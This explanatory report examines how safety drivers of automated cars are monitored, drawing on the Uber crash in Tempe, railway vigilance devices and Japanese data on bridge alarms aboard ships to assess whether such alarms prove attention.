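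California's vehicle regulator, the DMV, took a similar approach in its 2026 rules, amending its definition of a test driver to specify the person's tasks, including monitoring what is happening around the vehicle. The new definition clarifies the driver's responsibility but doesn't make monitoring easier to sustain.

In 2019 the NTSB asked the federal road safety regulator to require safety reports from companies testing automated cars, and to check that their plans included adequate monitoring of operators. Motional's 2026 report is still voluntary, as its title indicates. Without a common requirement, outsiders can't easily compare how closely companies watch their safety drivers.

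### Six seconds in Tempe

The Uber car was a modified Volvo travelling at about 44 mph on a lit road. The table combines data from the car's automated driving system with video of the operator.

| Time before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | Drives normally | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
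| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | Reclassifies her repeatedly as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 seconds | Recognises an imminent collision, but holds back braking for a second and gives no alert | Looking down |
| About 1 second | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounds an alert and begins a plan to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | Switches off as the operator takes over | Turns the wheel |
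| Impact | Already switched off | Hits the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h) |

The system tracked the pedestrian for more than four seconds before it detected the danger. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to watch for them.

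The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone, which Uber's rules prohibited. She looked down for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no input from her.

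Investigators concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond. They calculated that full braking would have stopped the car in time if it had begun about two seconds before the impact. That deadline is cautious because it is based on the time the car needed to stop, and a braking car covers less distance in that time than one travelling at constant speed. Two seconds before the impact, the car was about 38 metres away and needed about 21 metres to stop. An attentive driver could probably have braked almost a second later and still stopped short of the pedestrian, if the brakes reached full force at once.

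The missing alert probably made less difference than the missing braking. An alert 1.2 seconds before the impact would have come only about a fifth of a second before the operator looked up anyway. Uber's system delayed braking for a second to avoid sudden manoeuvres after false alarms. If avoiding the collision then required harder braking than the system's limit, it did not brake hard even to soften the impact. Uber relied on the operator to do that, but the system did not alert her at that moment that she needed to.

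The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo were concerned that the two systems' radars would interfere and that the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so its results may overstate the system's performance, but in a British test with a real Volvo and a moving dummy, the car also avoided the collision or slowed considerably.

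The Volvo's braking is a close parallel to automatic train protection, because it would have responded directly to the danger, whatever the operator was doing. After the crash, Uber solved the interference problem and left the Volvo's braking on. Motional now runs a separate emergency braking system, with its own sensors, alongside its automation.

### Why the operator was not watching

In September and October 2017, about five months before the crash, Uber cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The second employee had used a laptop to follow the car's path and record unusual events. Uber replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both tasks to the person in the driver's seat. The NTSB concluded that the change removed a safeguard and gave the remaining operator more to do.

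A second person does not always prevent an accident, since Beresfield's observer missed the same signals as the driver. Still, a colleague in the next seat at Tempe would probably have made it much harder for the safety driver to watch television. Two people on a night shift can both become drowsy, but if one decides to use a phone, the other can see it and object. The second employee might therefore have helped more at Tempe than at Beresfield, even while looking at a laptop part of the time.

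Investigators found no evidence that the Tempe operator was tired, unlike the drivers at Macdona and Jumperkine. They attributed her long distraction to automation complacency, the tendency to watch a system less carefully once it seems reliable. That explanation is plausible after 73 runs of the route. But a decline in vigilance during the trip can't explain her decision to stream the programme, because she had put the phone in place about 15 minutes before setting off and was streaming before she reached a public road.

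The Tempe operator was not the only one who used a phone. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its rule against phone use, even though it checked video infrequently and usually only after someone reported a problem. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of the Tempe operator before the crash, and she had received a performance award a few months earlier.

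One event on the trip resembles the railway cases. About 19 minutes before the crash, the automation alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She recorded the event on the tablet and switched the automation back on. Her prompt response shows that she was capable of driving at that moment, but not how she would behave for the next 19 minutes. Taking over also required her to drive the car, so her response was different from the automatic one that train drivers learn from using a vigilance device.

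### A railway timer on a city street

A car at 40 mph (64 km/h) covers 17.9 metres a second. If a vigilance device stays silent for 40 seconds and then warns for 10, as in the earlier railway example, the car travels

17.9 × 50 ≈ 890 metres

before the brakes come on. The Uber car was about 107 metres from the pedestrian when its system first detected her. In one alarm cycle, it could have covered that distance more than eight times.

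Suppose the device sounded every 50 seconds, regardless of what was on the road, and the operator looked up every time. By the investigators' cautious calculation, she had to start braking within 3.5 seconds of the first detection. The chance of an alarm in those 3.5 seconds is 3.5 ÷ 50, or 7%, and an alarm near the end of that time would leave her no time to recognise the danger.

Shortening the interval between alarms would not fix the design. An alarm in every 3.5-second period would mean more than 1,000 alarms an hour. Operators would soon respond automatically, and the alarms would distract them.

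A camera can monitor an operator continuously without requiring a response, but its warning can still come too late. If Uber's later camera had been in the car and had chimed after the operator looked away for three seconds, it would have sounded three seconds before the impact. She would then have had between one and two seconds to look up, understand what she saw and brake, which might not have been enough. But the camera would have sounded about seven times in the last three minutes alone. It would probably have helped most on one of her previous 73 runs, by showing a supervisor that she habitually looked away from the road.

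### Alarms on ships' bridges

Ships' watchkeepers offer another comparison because they often supervise an autopilot alone at night. Many ships have a bridge alarm that sounds if a sensor detects no movement by the watchkeeper for a set time. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Digest of Marine Accident Analyses* (2023) reviews 45 accidents in which watchkeepers on cargo ships and tankers had dozed off. Forty-three of the ships were on autopilot, and 43 had only one person on watch. Forty had the alarm, and it was switched on in 34 of them, but it did not sound on 33 of those 34.

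These figures don't mean that bridge alarms fail 97% of the time, because the review, like railway accident reports, leaves out people whom an alarm woke in time. It is still useful for showing how the alarms came to stay silent:

- On 16 ships, the sensor had probably mistaken a dozing person's movements for normal activity.
- On nine, the accident probably happened before the set time had passed.
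- On three, it was one or the other of these.
- On the remaining five, something covered the sensor, the wiring was faulty or investigators could not find the cause.

In one ship collision, the alarm's motion sensor pointed lower than the manufacturer recommended and picked up the dozing master's body and leg movements. The investigators thought he had been less alert partly because he believed the alarm would wake him. In another accident, a tanker ran aground during its alarm's seven-minute silent interval. The crew later shortened the interval to three minutes.

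The same problems occurred on railways. At Macdona, activity kept resetting the alerter, and the Jumperkine train passed its red signal while its vigilance device was silent. The timing problem is worse when hazards develop faster.

| Accident | Time available | Silent interval of the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Jumperkine | 194 seconds from the yellow signal to the red | 40 seconds |
| Beresfield | 91 seconds from the yellow signal to the red | 60 seconds |
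| Japanese tanker | Less than 7 minutes from dozing to grounding | 7 minutes |
| Tempe | 5.6 seconds from first detection to impact | No alarm fitted |

The ship accidents support the point that movement is poor evidence of wakefulness, but they don't reproduce the most important railway finding. The watchkeepers on the 33 ships with silent alarms had no alarm to answer, so these accidents can't show whether sailors answer alarms without looking at the sea.

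### The case for and against the comparison

The argument for applying railway evidence to cars is that the weakness lies in the people monitoring the automation, whatever the vehicle. The NTSB takes this view of automation complacency, citing evidence from industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. Dunn and colleagues, writing about railways, similarly argue that automation turns an active operator into a more passive supervisor, and that driver monitoring can benefit all forms of partly automated transport.

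Research on cars mostly points the same way. The Department for Transport review found that drivers were less attentive when a car controlled its own steering and speed than when they drove by hand, though the evidence on their engagement and workload was mixed. *Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability* (2021) cites earlier studies in which people with nothing else to do showed signs of fatigue after as little as 15 minutes of automated driving. But most of these people were not paid to watch the road, and a safety driver's training and supervision might reduce or increase these effects.

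The first argument against applying railway evidence to safety drivers is that their task differs from a train driver's. Dunn and colleagues warn that monitoring systems that work in cars may fail in locomotives because the control tasks "vary greatly", and the same caution applies to moving equipment or findings from trains to cars. The Department for Transport also advises against relying too heavily on studies of existing driver assistance when regulating more advanced systems. If evidence from one generation of car systems may not apply to the next, a response time or error rate measured in a locomotive is a weak basis for predicting what a safety driver will do.

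These objections are strongest against applying railway figures to safety drivers. They are weaker against the finding that a person can answer an alarm without attending to the task, because this depends on how people learn a repeated response. A safety driver who pressed a button every minute would get the same practice as a train driver. The railway evidence is therefore a good reason not to accept such presses as proof of attention, but it can't show how often safety drivers would miss a pedestrian.

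Safety drivers in lorries may resemble train drivers more closely than those in robotaxis do. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that companies could apply to test heavy automated vehicles on the state's roads. The companies must start with a safety driver, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Someone supervising a lorry on an empty motorway at night would have long spells with nothing to do, like the driver at Jumperkine, so the railway evidence on fatigue should apply better there than on a busy street. But if the lorry met a stopped car, its driver would still have only seconds to react.
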